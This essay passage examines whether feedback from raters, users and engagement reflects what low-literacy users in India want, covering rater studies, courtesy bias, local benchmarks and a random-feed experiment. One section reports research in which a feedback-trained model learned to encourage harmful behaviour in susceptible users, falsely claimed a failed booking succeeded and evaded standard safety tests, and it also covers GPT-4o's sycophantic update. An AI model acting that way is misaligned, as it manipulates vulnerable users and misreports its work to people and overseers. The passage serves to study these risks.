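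Age, politics and other personal traits explained little of the inconsistency in PluriHarms, so there is no reason to assume that less-schooled people have less stable preferences. Their ratings may still be less stable if the task suits them badly. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that raters can also interpret the same question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean something they can act on. Repeating the question would not reveal this, because each rater would answer consistently, and averaging their ratings would combine answers to two different questions.

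### What nearly everyone wants

Unrepresentative raters do little harm when they want the same thing as users. Kamla wants the correct dose of urea, and so would any rater who imagined being in her place. Developers can also train directly on questions with checkable answers, such as maths problems, where raters' tastes don't matter. According to Lambert, preference training mostly affects style and other qualities that are hard to measure.

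PRISM gives this view more support than its critics allow. Participants described in a few sentences how an AI model should behave, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted what they wrote into values. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the descriptions, and no other value in more than a quarter. The two researchers take this as a sign that people want different things. But a person who doesn't mention politeness in a short reply isn't asking for rudeness. Very few people asked for the opposite of the most popular values:

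| Value | Asked for it | Asked for the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 |
| Usefulness | 334 | 0 |
| Politeness | 331 | 4 |
| Being easy to understand | 291 | 1 |
| Seeming human | 131 | 76 |

Only the last of these is a real dispute. The row for ease of understanding is the most encouraging for low-literacy users, since almost nobody objected to clear answers, even among people comfortable with written English. However, that row also includes requests for openness about sources and uncertainty.

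People can agree on a word and still mean different things by it. Some participants wanted truth to come from experts, while others wanted unpopular views that experts reject. People must differ at least as much over what is easy to understand, since a bulleted list that is clear to someone reading it is tedious when heard aloud.

Schooling made some difference even within this group. Participants with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness and about 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. These results are exploratory, and all the participants could write English. The differences are also much smaller than the 60-point gap between groups A and B, which is only an assumption in the example. With an 11-point gap, the choice of raters would determine the outcome only when opinion was already closely divided.

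Raters who want accurate answers may also fail to recognise them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 replies that made factual claims, nine of them with at least one error. In two cases, the participant had chosen the option with the most mistakes. A software engineer who cares about the truth might do the same when comparing two answers about wheat rust. The ratings would then fail Kamla because the rater lacks knowledge, and recruiting an agronomist would help more than recruiting another farmer.

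The raters' backgrounds are therefore most likely to matter for length, tone, choice of language, when to ask the user a question and when to refuse. In all of these areas, harm to low-literacy users is still only inferred. The known raters differ from low-literacy users, and the formula shows that such a difference could reverse what an assistant learns. But none of these studies compared a reward model's scores with the choices of low-literacy users.

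Researchers could make the comparison by playing pairs of spoken answers to several hundred farmers in their own language, recording which answer each farmer prefers, and checking how often a reward model gives that answer the higher score. They would also need to repeat some pairs to see whether the farmers choose consistently, and have ordinary raters judge the same answers. If the farmers' choices were consistent and the reward model matched the raters much more often than the farmers, that would be good evidence that the ratings don't represent the farmers' preferences. An agronomist should also check every answer for accuracy, because a farmer may prefer one that recommends the wrong dose.

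## Feedback from low-literacy users

A developer could train on users' own reactions instead of relying on paid raters. Many assistants show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, and a voice service can ask "Did this help you?" and record the answer. Kamla's opinion would then count directly, but only if she responds, means what she says, and can tell a good answer from a bad one. These conditions can fail separately, and fixing one does little for the others.

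### Who responds

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people each ask an assistant one question. Half are fluent readers and half are low-literacy users. Among the fluent readers, 80% are satisfied with the answer and 5% rate it. Among the low-literacy users, 40% are satisfied and 1% rate it.

| | Fluent users | Low-literacy users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Satisfied users | 400 | 200 | 600 (60%) |
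| Ratings received | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Positive ratings | 20 | 2 | 22 (73%) |

The company sees 73% approval when the true figure is 60%. Pollsters correct this kind of error by weighting. Each fluent rating stands for 500 / 25 = 20 users and each low-literacy rating for 500 / 5 = 100, so the weighted approval is

(20 × 20 + 2 × 100) / 1,000 = 60%

This result is exactly right only because two of the five low-literacy ratings happened to be positive. Each of those five ratings moves the weighted figure by ten points, compared with two points for a fluent user's rating. If five people respond at random from a group in which 40% are satisfied, the chance of exactly two positive ratings is only 35%. The chance of four or more is 9%, and the low-literacy users would then look at least as satisfied as everyone else.

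Weighting therefore removes a consistent error but increases the typical size of the random error, called the standard error, from 7.6 points to 11.7. To estimate low-literacy users' satisfaction to within ten points with 95% confidence, the company would need about 92 of their ratings. At a 1% response rate, it would have to ask about 9,200 low-literacy users.

The company also has to know which users belong in which group. Few apps ask about schooling, voice notes are an unreliable sign of low literacy because many graduates send them too, and on a shared phone the person using the app may not be the account holder.

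Even a large, correctly labelled sample is biased if the people who respond differ from those in the same group who don't. Suppose satisfied low-literacy users respond 2% of the time, while dissatisfied ones mostly give up on the app and respond a third of 1% of the time. The company again gets five ratings, but now four are positive, so the weighted approval is 80%. In another service, annoyed users might respond more often, and the error would run the other way. A company can't tell from the ratings alone which is happening, so someone has to contact a random sample of the people who didn't respond.

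### Polite answers

Suppose the company does all that, but half of the dissatisfied low-literacy users say they are satisfied because it seems rude to complain. Their recorded satisfaction is then 40% + 30% = 70%, and the weighted approval is 75%. A million more ratings would still give 75%. Weighting can't correct this error because it only changes how much each answer counts, and some of the answers are wrong.

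*Yours is Better!* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) provides the best measurement of this effect, based on interviews in Bangalore with 250 auto-rickshaw drivers and 200 students at an elite science institute. In the first experiment, an interviewer showed each man the same 21-second music video on two identical phones. She said one phone used her new video player, asked for his honest opinion, and then asked which video looked better or whether they looked the same. Across all the interviews, 103 men preferred the video on the phone she had linked to her player and 41 preferred the other, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. When the interviewer was a foreigner working through a translator, the drivers preferred hers by 35 to 7.

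In the second experiment, the researchers made one video worse by cutting its resolution from 640 × 480 to 120 × 90 and halving its frame rate. In some interviews, the interviewer said that the worse video used her player. In others, she didn't link herself to either video. Each group had 50 men.

| Participants | Whose player showed the bad video | Preferred the bad video | Preferred the good video | Saw no difference |
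|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Nobody's | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers | Local interviewer's | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers | Foreign interviewer's, with translator | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students | Nobody's | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students | Foreign interviewer's | 10 | 38 | 2 |

The 27 to 19 split in favour of the bad video could be chance, but the rise from 4 drivers to 27 is too large to be. A foreign researcher testing her own product on these men would therefore not have found out that it was the worse one. The experiment can't separate the effect of a foreigner from the effect of having two people beside the rickshaw, because the foreign researcher always came with a translator.

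The drivers usually had some high-school education, so they were not low-literacy users on the whole. The study also included no women. The students' answers shifted too, but less, so the bias is not limited to people with little schooling. It seems to grow with the social distance between the person asking and the person answering, and that distance would be even greater between a software company's staff and Kamla.

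Asking people to explain their answers doesn't expose the problem. One student who was shown two identical videos praised one for its better frame rate. Dell and colleagues concluded that many participants had sincerely come to believe the interviewer's version was better.

A thumbs-up button involves no interviewer, so it may be less affected by this. The experiment more closely resembles how small projects usually evaluate a farm or health assistant, where the charity that installed the app sends someone a month later to ask whether it helps. A voice assistant that asks about its own answer probably falls between the two.

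According to a World Bank blog post on the same problem in aid programmes, evaluators usually try to separate the survey from the programme, measure what people do, or use methods designed for sensitive questions. One of these methods, the list experiment, needs no reading. A random half of the farmers hears four harmless statements, such as "I own a radio", and each farmer says only how many are true. The other half hears the same four plus "The assistant's advice was no use to me". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of farmers found the advice useless, and none of them had to say so directly. The method needs a much larger sample because the harmless statements add noise, and it gives only a total, so a developer can't learn from it which answers were bad.

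Dell and colleagues recommend asking for facts instead of opinions. A caller could ask Kamla a week later whether she applied the urea and what colour the leaves are. She has less reason to give a polite answer about leaf colour than about the assistant, but rain or a neighbour's advice may have affected the leaves as much as the assistant did.

### Answers that users cannot check

A sincere rating can also be mistaken. Kamla can judge whether she understood an answer, whether it was in her language and whether she can afford what it recommends. But she may not know whether the dose is right, and if she can't read the label on the sack, she can't easily check.

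High trust in AI can further reduce feedback about its failures. In *Because AI is 100% right and safe*, Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022) interviewed 32 people in India and surveyed another 459. Of the survey respondents, 79.2% said they would accept decisions made by AI. The researchers use "AI authority" to mean AI's power to influence what people do without adequate evidence that the system works well. The attitudes they found included forgiveness and self-blame. A user who thinks she asked badly is unlikely to press thumbs-down, so the developer may never learn that the system misheard her.

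Larger surveys also find high trust in AI in India, but they reveal little about low-literacy users. In a 2025 survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, 76% of Indian respondents were willing to trust AI, compared with an average of 46%, according to Open's *In AI India Trusts*. KPMG's report on the survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), explains that the respondents were members of research panels who answered online. This method would exclude most people who struggle to read. Ipsos (2026) found trust mixed with scepticism among Indians, but its 1,000 respondents were affluent consumers, also interviewed online. People with less schooling might trust AI more than these groups do, or they might be warier of it after a few bad answers.

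Trusting an assistant that is usually right is sensible, and it spoils feedback only if people also give high ratings to wrong answers. Uncritical trust can also harm the users themselves. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI advice without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who engaged with the reasoning. A more useful experiment for understanding feedback would give low-literacy users a mixture of right and wrong answers and compare the ratings. Limited schooling is unlikely to be the only reason people rate wrong answers highly, because even PRISM's English-speaking crowdworkers sometimes chose the reply with the most mistakes.

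### What a model learns from approval

Politeness and misplaced trust have different effects once a developer trains on the ratings. If Kamla politely approves of every answer, her ratings hide her dissatisfaction and contain no information about which answer is better, but they mostly reinforce what the assistant already does. Misplaced trust is more dangerous because her approval then depends on something other than accuracy. If she gives a thumbs-up to 90% of answers that confidently name a dose and to 60% of answers that first ask her to check the leaf for powder, an assistant trained on her ratings would learn to name a dose.

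It might learn to do so only for people like her. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe. In most conversations, a separate copy of it played the user and rated the replies. The researchers then trained the assistant towards replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

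In one set of conversations, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as going back to drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a minority, whose background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage the harmful behaviour in that minority while advising everyone else properly, even when the minority was only 2% of users. It did so because its training objective favours whatever response each group rewards. Removing the hints about gullibility made little difference, as long as some other cue distinguished the two groups.

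In another set, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. This case is closer to Kamla's, because these users' only disadvantage was that they couldn't check whether the chatbot was telling the truth.

The obvious safeguards only partly helped. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about success but started talking users out of the trip. Adding standard safety data improved the model's scores on tests for flattery and toxicity but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when that data made up three-quarters of the training data. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored no differently from the original on these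 tests, so a developer relying on them would not have noticed the harmful behaviour.

The simulation assumed users who reliably reward harmful replies, and low literacy doesn't make a person gullible. The mechanism still carries over, but it needs a group that rewards different answers and some sign of who belongs to it. Voice notes, short sentences and unusual spelling all give clues about a user's schooling. A low response rate doesn't offer much protection either. In the invented example, low-literacy users supply 5 of the 30 ratings, or about 17%, which is far more than 2%. It is unknown whether they do reward worse answers, and on which subjects.

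Ratings from real people can also teach a model to mislead. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which preference training led models to mislead human raters on factual and programming questions. Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters are harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about the rater and can learn only tactics that work on raters in general.

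The best-known case in a commercial product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. That May, the company wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

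This is better evidence than a simulation would be that user approval can push a model in a bad direction. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, and its account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings or compare different groups of users. The trial is more worrying for a service aimed at low-literacy users, because a company that checks its training against the same users' approval will see approval rise even if the model has become worse.

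### Local raters, spoken reasons

A developer can avoid some of these problems by paying people who resemble the users to compare answers under controlled conditions. Microsoft ran a large project of this kind for Indian languages, called Pariksha, with Karya, a company that offers paid data work across India with a focus on rural and marginalised communities. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) reports about 90,000 ratings of 30 models in ten languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions per language: five about health, five about money and ten about local culture. One Telugu question asks why a woman's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child.

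Karya's workers did the task on a smartphone. The app showed them a question and two answers without naming the models. They chose one answer or called it a tie, then recorded a spoken reason. Three people judged each pair. In a separate task, workers scored single answers for language, quality and invented facts. They earned 10 rupees per judgement, which took about five minutes.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that ordinary comparisons don't reveal why someone preferred an answer or how strongly. Spoken reasons make up for this, and they also suit people who find typing hard. But the workers still had to read two answers of up to 300 words, and to search the web when checking for invented facts, so the job excluded anyone who couldn't read the answers. The team recorded nothing about the workers except that they were native speakers, so Pariksha can't show whether schooling affected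 their choices.

Watts and colleagues also had GPT-4 do the same tasks and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If raters agree 70% of the time and chance alone would produce 40%, kappa is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

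| | Between people | Between people and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Choosing, cultural questions only | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Scoring one answer | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Scoring, cultural questions only | 0.47 | 0.24 |

When choosing the better of two answers, GPT-4 could stand in for a worker nearly as well as another worker could. It was much worse at scoring a single answer, particularly in Bengali and Odia. It also picked a winner too often. When people had judged that both answers contained invented facts, GPT-4 still picked one 87% of the time, compared with 53% for the workers.

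Based on the examples they read, the researchers thought people preferred friendly, well-formatted answers with colloquial language and examples. Workers also tended to choose the longer answer, slightly more than GPT-4 did. Local raters may therefore not always want short answers, as group B did in the invented example about preference training. But these workers were reading the answers, not listening to them, and in 2024 a short answer in Odia may have been a bad one.

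### Questions from the community

Twenty questions per language can't cover what people ask about, so Karya, Microsoft Research India and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an American non-profit, started a second project, Samiksha, that focuses on the questions. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes its first round, on health. The researchers interviewed five Indian health organisations about what people ask and what a good answer looks like. Fifteen native speakers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam.

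Some of these questions would probably not appear in a translated medical exam. One writer asked whether papaya leaves help with dengue. Another said the older women at home wanted a newborn breastfed at once but the hospital's doctors prevented it, and asked what to do. The women's advice matches the standard medical recommendation, so an assistant that automatically sided with the doctors would be wrong.

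CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives an example from the project's later work. A woman writes in mixed Hindi and English that her husband sometimes hits her, that she doesn't want to send him to jail, and that she wants to be safe. The chatbot replies in English with a section of the domestic violence law. A better reply, modelled on a helpline counsellor's experience, offers her a confidential number to call and continues in her mix of languages. A rater checking only for legal accuracy might pass the first reply.

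But the people who wrote Samiksha's health questions were not low-literacy users. Fourteen of the 15 had at least an undergraduate education, and all were aged 19 to 36 and used chatbots regularly. Twelve of them were also among the 23 people who rated the answers. The team also had real users' questions from the health organisations' chatbots, but it removed the unintelligible ones, which may be the kind that a misheard voice note or an unpractised typist produces. It then tested the models only on the questions that the 15 people had written.

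Raters judged each answer's clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and recorded a voice note for every rating. Their scores correlated at only about 0.13 with those of either GPT-4o or Sarvam-M, an Indian model, while the two models' scores correlated at 0.40 with each other. For helpfulness, the correlation between the raters' scores and Sarvam-M's was almost zero. Overall, the raters preferred answers from another model, Qwen3, while GPT-4o's ratings favored Sarvam-M's.

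This result is not directly comparable with Pariksha's, which looks much better, because the two numbers measure different things. The automated judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks, which left little variation to correlate with the human ratings. Inconsistent human ratings would also lower the correlation. The human raters were not necessarily right about accuracy, because they relied on general knowledge to judge whether an answer seemed trustworthy and had no reference answer to compare it with. They are better judges of clarity than the automated ones, but a doctor would be a better judge of whether an answer about dengue is accurate.

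CIP reports that Samiksha has since grown to more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and over 100,000 human evaluations, on subjects including farming and education. Experts now also check a sample of the ratings. CIP says the experts' judgements matched the raters' but gives no figures.

Hamna and colleagues name as the African counterpart AfriMed-QA, a set of medical questions built with input from users and medical experts. They describe it as limited to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, so it tests a model's medical knowledge better than its ability to explain things to a patient. CIP lists Uganda among the countries interested in copying Samiksha.

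### From ratings to better models

These projects have mostly produced model rankings. CIP mentions "signals from AI labs" that the approach is useful, but doesn't name any assistant that has been retrained on the data. The closest example is research on automated judges. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares 42 judges, including some that the researchers fine-tuned or trained on preferences, with about 87,600 human labels in eight Indian languages. Part of the data comes from Samiksha. According to the paper's subtitle, consensus between models "is not human alignment", so a developer can't replace human raters by averaging several automated ones.

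Other teams have trained assistants on Indian-language preferences. *Pragyaan* (2025) used 100,000 examples and had a language model grade the resulting answers from 1 to 5. Such grades matched people's poorly in Samiksha, so a higher grade would be weak evidence that Indian users got better answers, and no evidence about low-literacy users. Grading with a language model is common, and *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, lists several studies that never checked their automated judge against people.

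Digital Futures Lab's *User Research Participant-led Prompting Experiments with LLM Chatbots* describes exploratory sessions in which new users and non-users in India, from places where people don't read English, tried out chatbots. Sessions like these can reach low-literacy users and uncover problems that nobody thought to ask about, but they are too small and informal to supply training data.

The proposed test in which farmers compare spoken answers could borrow a check from the Bangalore experiment and include some pairs where one answer is obviously broken, such as one cut off halfway. If farmers often prefer the broken answer when they think it belongs to the organisation running the test, their other choices are not worth training on. If they reliably reject it, they are at least listening and willing to criticise.

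## Feeds ranked by engagement

A feed collects feedback while people scroll, whereas a developer who wants a farmer's opinion of an answer has to ask for it. Each video that Kamla watches or skips adds to the data used to choose what she sees next. This avoids low response rates and polite answers, because everyone who opens the app supplies data without being asked. But the data help her only if what she does with a video shows whether she wanted it.

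### How a post reaches the top

X, formerly Twitter, described the steps for ranking posts in notes published with its ranking code (X, 2026). The app is mostly text, so it is of little use to people who can't read, but video apps rank posts in much the same way.

The system first gathers candidate posts. X takes recent posts from accounts the user follows, adds posts from elsewhere that resemble those the user has engaged with, and drops duplicates, old posts and anything from blocked accounts. *Algorithmic Drivers of Hate Speech on Social Media* (Kalra, 2023) describes this step at a TikTok-like Indian platform, later given the pseudonym TipTop. Each day, the platform picks about 10,000 candidates for each user from some 2 million posts in the user's language, based on the user's age and gender and the post's genre. It then scores the top 100 again, using the user's earlier engagement with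 different kinds of posts.

Next, X's model predicts how likely the person is to take each of 15 actions, including liking, replying, sharing, playing a video, lingering on a post and tapping "not interested". The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

Score = Σ weight × P(action)

Actions that suggest dislike, such as blocking or reporting an author, have negative weights. X then lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, sorts the posts by score, and filters out spam and gore.

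In an invented example, a feed ranks two videos about yellow wheat leaves. One is from the tonic seller. In the other, a government adviser shows how to check a leaf for rust.

| Action | Weight | Tonic video | Rust video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching to the end | 1 | 60% | 35% |
| Sharing | 2 | 2% | 8% |
| Tapping "not interested" | −10 | 5% | 1% |

The tonic video scores 0.60 + 0.04 − 0.50 = 0.14 and the rust video 0.35 + 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.41, so the rust video comes first. But these predictions are for somebody who uses the "not interested" button, which is often inside a menu. Kamla can't read the menu and never taps the button, so the model would learn to predict a near-zero probability that she will tap it. Without that term, the tonic video scores about 0.64 and the rust video about 0.51, so she sees the tonic video first.

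Changing a weight can reverse the order again. If the company raises the weight on sharing from 2 to 10, Kamla's scores become 0.80 for the tonic and 1.15 for the rust video. The rust video ranks higher whenever that weight is above about 4.2. At any weight, whether the tonic works affects its score only through what viewers do.

Companies seldom publish their ranking weights, and X's 2026 notes give the formula without the numbers. Twitter's 2023 code came with a file that listed some weights. Taken at face value, they made a reply count as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered count as much as 75, according to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* The weight would have been the same whether the reply was angry or grateful.

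The person's response then becomes new training data. If the tonic video came first, the app collects data on how Kamla reacts to tonic videos and very little on how she would have reacted to the adviser. TipTop mixes a small proportion of random posts into its feeds partly for this reason, but a few posts drawn at random from 2 million are unlikely to include the adviser's.

### What an unskipped video means

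*On Gradient Boosted Decision Trees and Neural Rankers* (2023), a paper about ranking at ShareChat, an Indian platform with posts in 18 languages, explicitly makes the usual assumption that every engagement signal, including playing a video, is a sign of "positive user intent". The signals it examined tend to rise and fall together, which is some support for combining them. But this doesn't show that people wanted what they watched, since a shocking video could also get more plays, comments and shares.

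Lingering on a post is an especially doubtful signal. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argued that ranking posts by it would promote trashy content that people can't help staring at. Twitter's 2023 code didn't appear to use this signal, but X's current model predicts whether users will linger.

Feeds can also react to very short viewing times. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) cites a 2022 finding that watching at least a quarter of a TikTok video significantly affected later recommendations. For a 20-second video, that is five seconds. Someone who can read the caption may skip sooner, but Kamla may need those five seconds to find out what the video is about. The app would then mistake her attempt to understand the video for interest in it.

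Leaving a video running can have the same effect. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) used automated accounts on YouTube Shorts that waited for different lengths of time before moving on. Accounts that skipped after three seconds later got videos with different levels of engagement than accounts that stayed for 60 seconds. YouTube also began making every fifth video an advertisement when an account seemed willing to watch anything. A phone left playing on a table, or used by another family member, could look like that account.

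People can correct a feed by skipping quickly, but only if they know that skipping matters. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020) found that some viewers didn't believe an algorithm was choosing anything for them. Those viewers were not low-literacy users, and nobody appears to have done a similar study of low-literacy users. There are good reasons to expect that a tap, a replay or an unskipped video matches what a user wanted less often for low-literacy users than for fluent readers, but nobody appears to have measured how often it does. An app could estimate this by asking aloud, after a random sample of videos, whether the viewer wants more like the last one.

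### A random feed for two million people

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports the largest experiment on an Indian feed, which tested the effect of removing personalisation. Kalra worked with TipTop, a platform with about 200 million users, including many of the urban and rural poor. From February 2023, about 2 million randomly chosen users saw posts selected without regard to their preferences, while 6 million controls kept the usual feed. None of them knew about the experiment, so they had no reason to change their behaviour because of it.

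The main results come from a much smaller group of 231,814 people, 63,041 of whom had the random feed. All used the app in Hindi and had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022, and 70% were men. The table shows averages for the first month.

| Per user | Usual feed | Random feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the app | 7.1 hours | 4.6 hours | −35% |
| Posts viewed | 247 | 211 | −14% |
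| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | 0.38 | −20% |
| Chance of sharing a toxic post once seen | 4.0% | 4.7% | +18% |

Time on the app fell much more than the number of posts viewed, so people were scrolling faster, presumably because less of what they saw interested them. The toxic share of an average user's feed fell only from 7.4% to 6.8%, so much of the drop in toxic posts viewed came from people using the app less. In a newer summary of the experiment, *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour*, Kalra (2026) keeps the 27% figure and attributes it mainly to people with more interest in toxic posts using the app less.

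The averages combine opposite effects on different users. Among the fifth of users whose feeds had been most toxic, the random feed cut toxic posts from 38 to 19 in the month, and these users viewed 23% fewer posts of all kinds. Personalisation had been filtering out some toxic posts for the fifth whose feeds had been least toxic. With the random feed, they saw 13 toxic posts instead of 10 and viewed as many posts as before.

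Kalra also surveyed about 8,400 users, mostly by phone. Heavy viewers of toxic posts who got the random feed reported spending more time on other video apps than similar users with the usual feed. This evidence that people moved elsewhere is fairly weak because the result narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06) and relies on people's memory of their own screen time. The survey found no difference in political attitudes and was large enough to rule out a shift of five percentage points.

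Kalra's measure of toxicity is also imprecise. Perspective, a Google tool, scored the text on each post from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to drive people out of a discussion, and Kalra counted anything above 0.2 as toxic. At that cut-off, the scores matched human judgements of hatefulness rather poorly, with an F1 score of 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. A post that mocked politicians in Bihar as a procession of thieves counted as toxic, but one that called people dead if they stayed silent while others attacked their religion did not. Because Perspective scored text, it would have missed abuse that was only spoken.

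The result depends on the cut-off. At 0.3, the level set in the 2023 plan, the toxic share of views fell only from 3.0% to 2.9%. At 0.4, which leaves only the most abusive posts, the share rose slightly, from 0.30% to 0.33%. The random feed clearly reduced posts that Perspective scored as moderately rude or hostile, but it may not have reduced the most abusive ones.

None of the published results compare users by schooling, region or language. Kalra left out the dozen other languages on the platform to keep the text analysis accurate, and TipTop's records contain age, gender and location but not education. The plan did mention the price of each user's phone, which would be a crude but usable guide to income. The experiment included many low-literacy, mobile-first users, but no one can currently identify them in the data.

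### Amplifying harm or serving tastes

Critics of engagement ranking say it pushes hateful posts at people who would otherwise see few of them. Kalra leans towards the opposite view, that the feed mostly gives people what they already like. The experiment provides some evidence for both views.

The ranking amplified toxic posts in the sense that the usual feed showed more of them than the random one, and nearly twice as many to the users who saw the most. But when TipTop showed the heaviest viewers fewer of these posts, they used the app less, shared a larger fraction of the toxic posts they still saw, and apparently went elsewhere. This suggests that the feed had not been pushing unwanted posts at them.

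The higher rate of sharing is weaker evidence than it seems for Kalra's interpretation that people seek out what they like. Only 0.004% of the posts that users shared came from searches. Someone who sends one angry post a week to a WhatsApp group will share a fifth of the angry posts they see if shown five, and a third if shown three, without wanting them any more than before. The toxic posts in a random feed may also differ from those the ranking would have picked.

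To estimate the feed's influence, Kalra used a model in which the toxic share of what a person passes on (s) depends on the toxic share of their feed (q) and their own taste for such posts (p):

s = q^θ × p^(1−θ)

If θ is 1, people copy their feed, and if it is 0, the feed has no influence. The estimate is 0.16, with an uncertainty range of about 0.04 to 0.27. Under this model, halving the toxic share of a user's feed would cut the toxic share of what they pass on by about 10%, since 0.5^0.16 is roughly 0.90.

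Nobody can observe p. The model assumes that the feed already matched each person's taste exactly before the experiment, and that taste doesn't change. If somebody had come to enjoy hateful posts through two years of scrolling, the model would treat that as a taste they had all along. The match also looks doubtful because about 7.6% of the posts people viewed in the control group were toxic, compared with 2.6% of the posts they shared. Some people may enjoy viewing toxic posts that they would be embarrassed to send to relatives, but others may be seeing more of them than they want.

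The experiment can therefore separate the effect of one month's ranking from the habits people already had, which were hard to change. It can't show where those habits came from, because Kalra's sample left out everyone who joined after the start. TipTop would have to give new users random feeds from their first day to test that. The experiment also can't show whether ranking encourages creators to make more hateful posts, because only 1% of users got the random feed, so creators had no reason to change what they posted.

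People leaving a worse feed also doesn't prove that the old one served them well. The 2023 plan notes that heavy use may reflect habit and poor self-control. It proposed asking users how hard they found it to stop scrolling and having them choose between cash and keeping the feed they'd had in recent weeks. These measures would get closer to what users want than viewing time does. The 2025 paper leaves mental health and addiction to later work. Hate speech is also only one kind of bad recommendation. It mostly harms the people it targets, whereas the tonic video harms Kamla herself, and the experiment didn't measure anything like it.

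Wholly random posts are also a blunt remedy. Kalra's simulations suggest that a feed with 60% random posts would reduce toxic sharing mostly by changing what people share, while one with 80% or more would do so mostly by driving them away. A more selective change may have fewer drawbacks. In an eight-week experiment with politically active Americans on Bluesky, a social network similar to X, researchers lowered the ranking of toxic posts and of people who post constantly. Exposure to toxic content fell and people enjoyed the platform as much as before, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). But this method needs software that recognises toxic posts in the user's language, and Kalra's results with Perspective show that such software was still imprecise in Hindi.

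Kalra roughly estimates that TipTop, a platform with 200 million users, would have lost only about 4 million rupees ($48,000) in advertising revenue in the first month if it had given everyone a random feed. The estimate covers only the advertisements people would have seen that month, and a company would worry more about users who never came back.

### From one account in Kerala to systematic audits

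Researchers without a platform's cooperation can still set up an account and watch what it receives. A Facebook researcher used this method on 4 February 2019, opening an account as if living in Kerala, in southern India. For three weeks the researcher followed every recommendation to join a group, watch a video or visit a page. The feed filled with hate speech, misinformation and celebrations of violence, according to The New York Times' *In India, Facebook Struggles to Combat Misinformation and Hate Speech*, which reported on an internal document about the test. The researcher wrote of seeing a great many images of dead people.

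This shows that Facebook's recommendations could lead a new user there without any search for violent material, but not how often they did. The test used one account, with no second one for comparison, and it accepted every suggestion, which few people do. A different first group might have led to groups about cricket. A newcomer who can't read the names of the groups might accept more suggestions than most, but that is a guess. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) criticises automated test accounts for similar reasons, calling their behaviour artificial, and warns that such findings date quickly, so this 2019 result may not describe Facebook today.

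Better audits run many accounts that differ in one respect at a time. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) describes such an audit in Kyrgyzstan, where parents worried that YouTube was steering their children away from content in Kyrgyz. The researchers programmed accounts to imitate different users, recorded what YouTube recommended, and labelled the language of each video. They also tested whether showing an interest in local content changed the recommendations. The same design could test whether an account in eastern Uttar Pradesh that watches Bhojpuri farming videos is shown more of them or increasingly shown videos in standard Hindi. No audit of this kind in an Indian language appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

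The closest evidence for an African language is from Ethiopia. Nigatu and Raji (2024), in *I Searched for a Religious Song in Amharic*, interviewed 15 people and analysed 9,313 search results and 3,336 recommendations, focusing on sexual content that broke YouTube's rules. *AutoLike* (2025) summarises the findings as showing that YouTube could recommend such content even to people who had searched for something harmless, such as a television show. This is a clear case of a feed recommending something other than what people had told YouTube they wanted, though 15 interviews can't show how common it is among Amharic speakers.

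### Moderation by language

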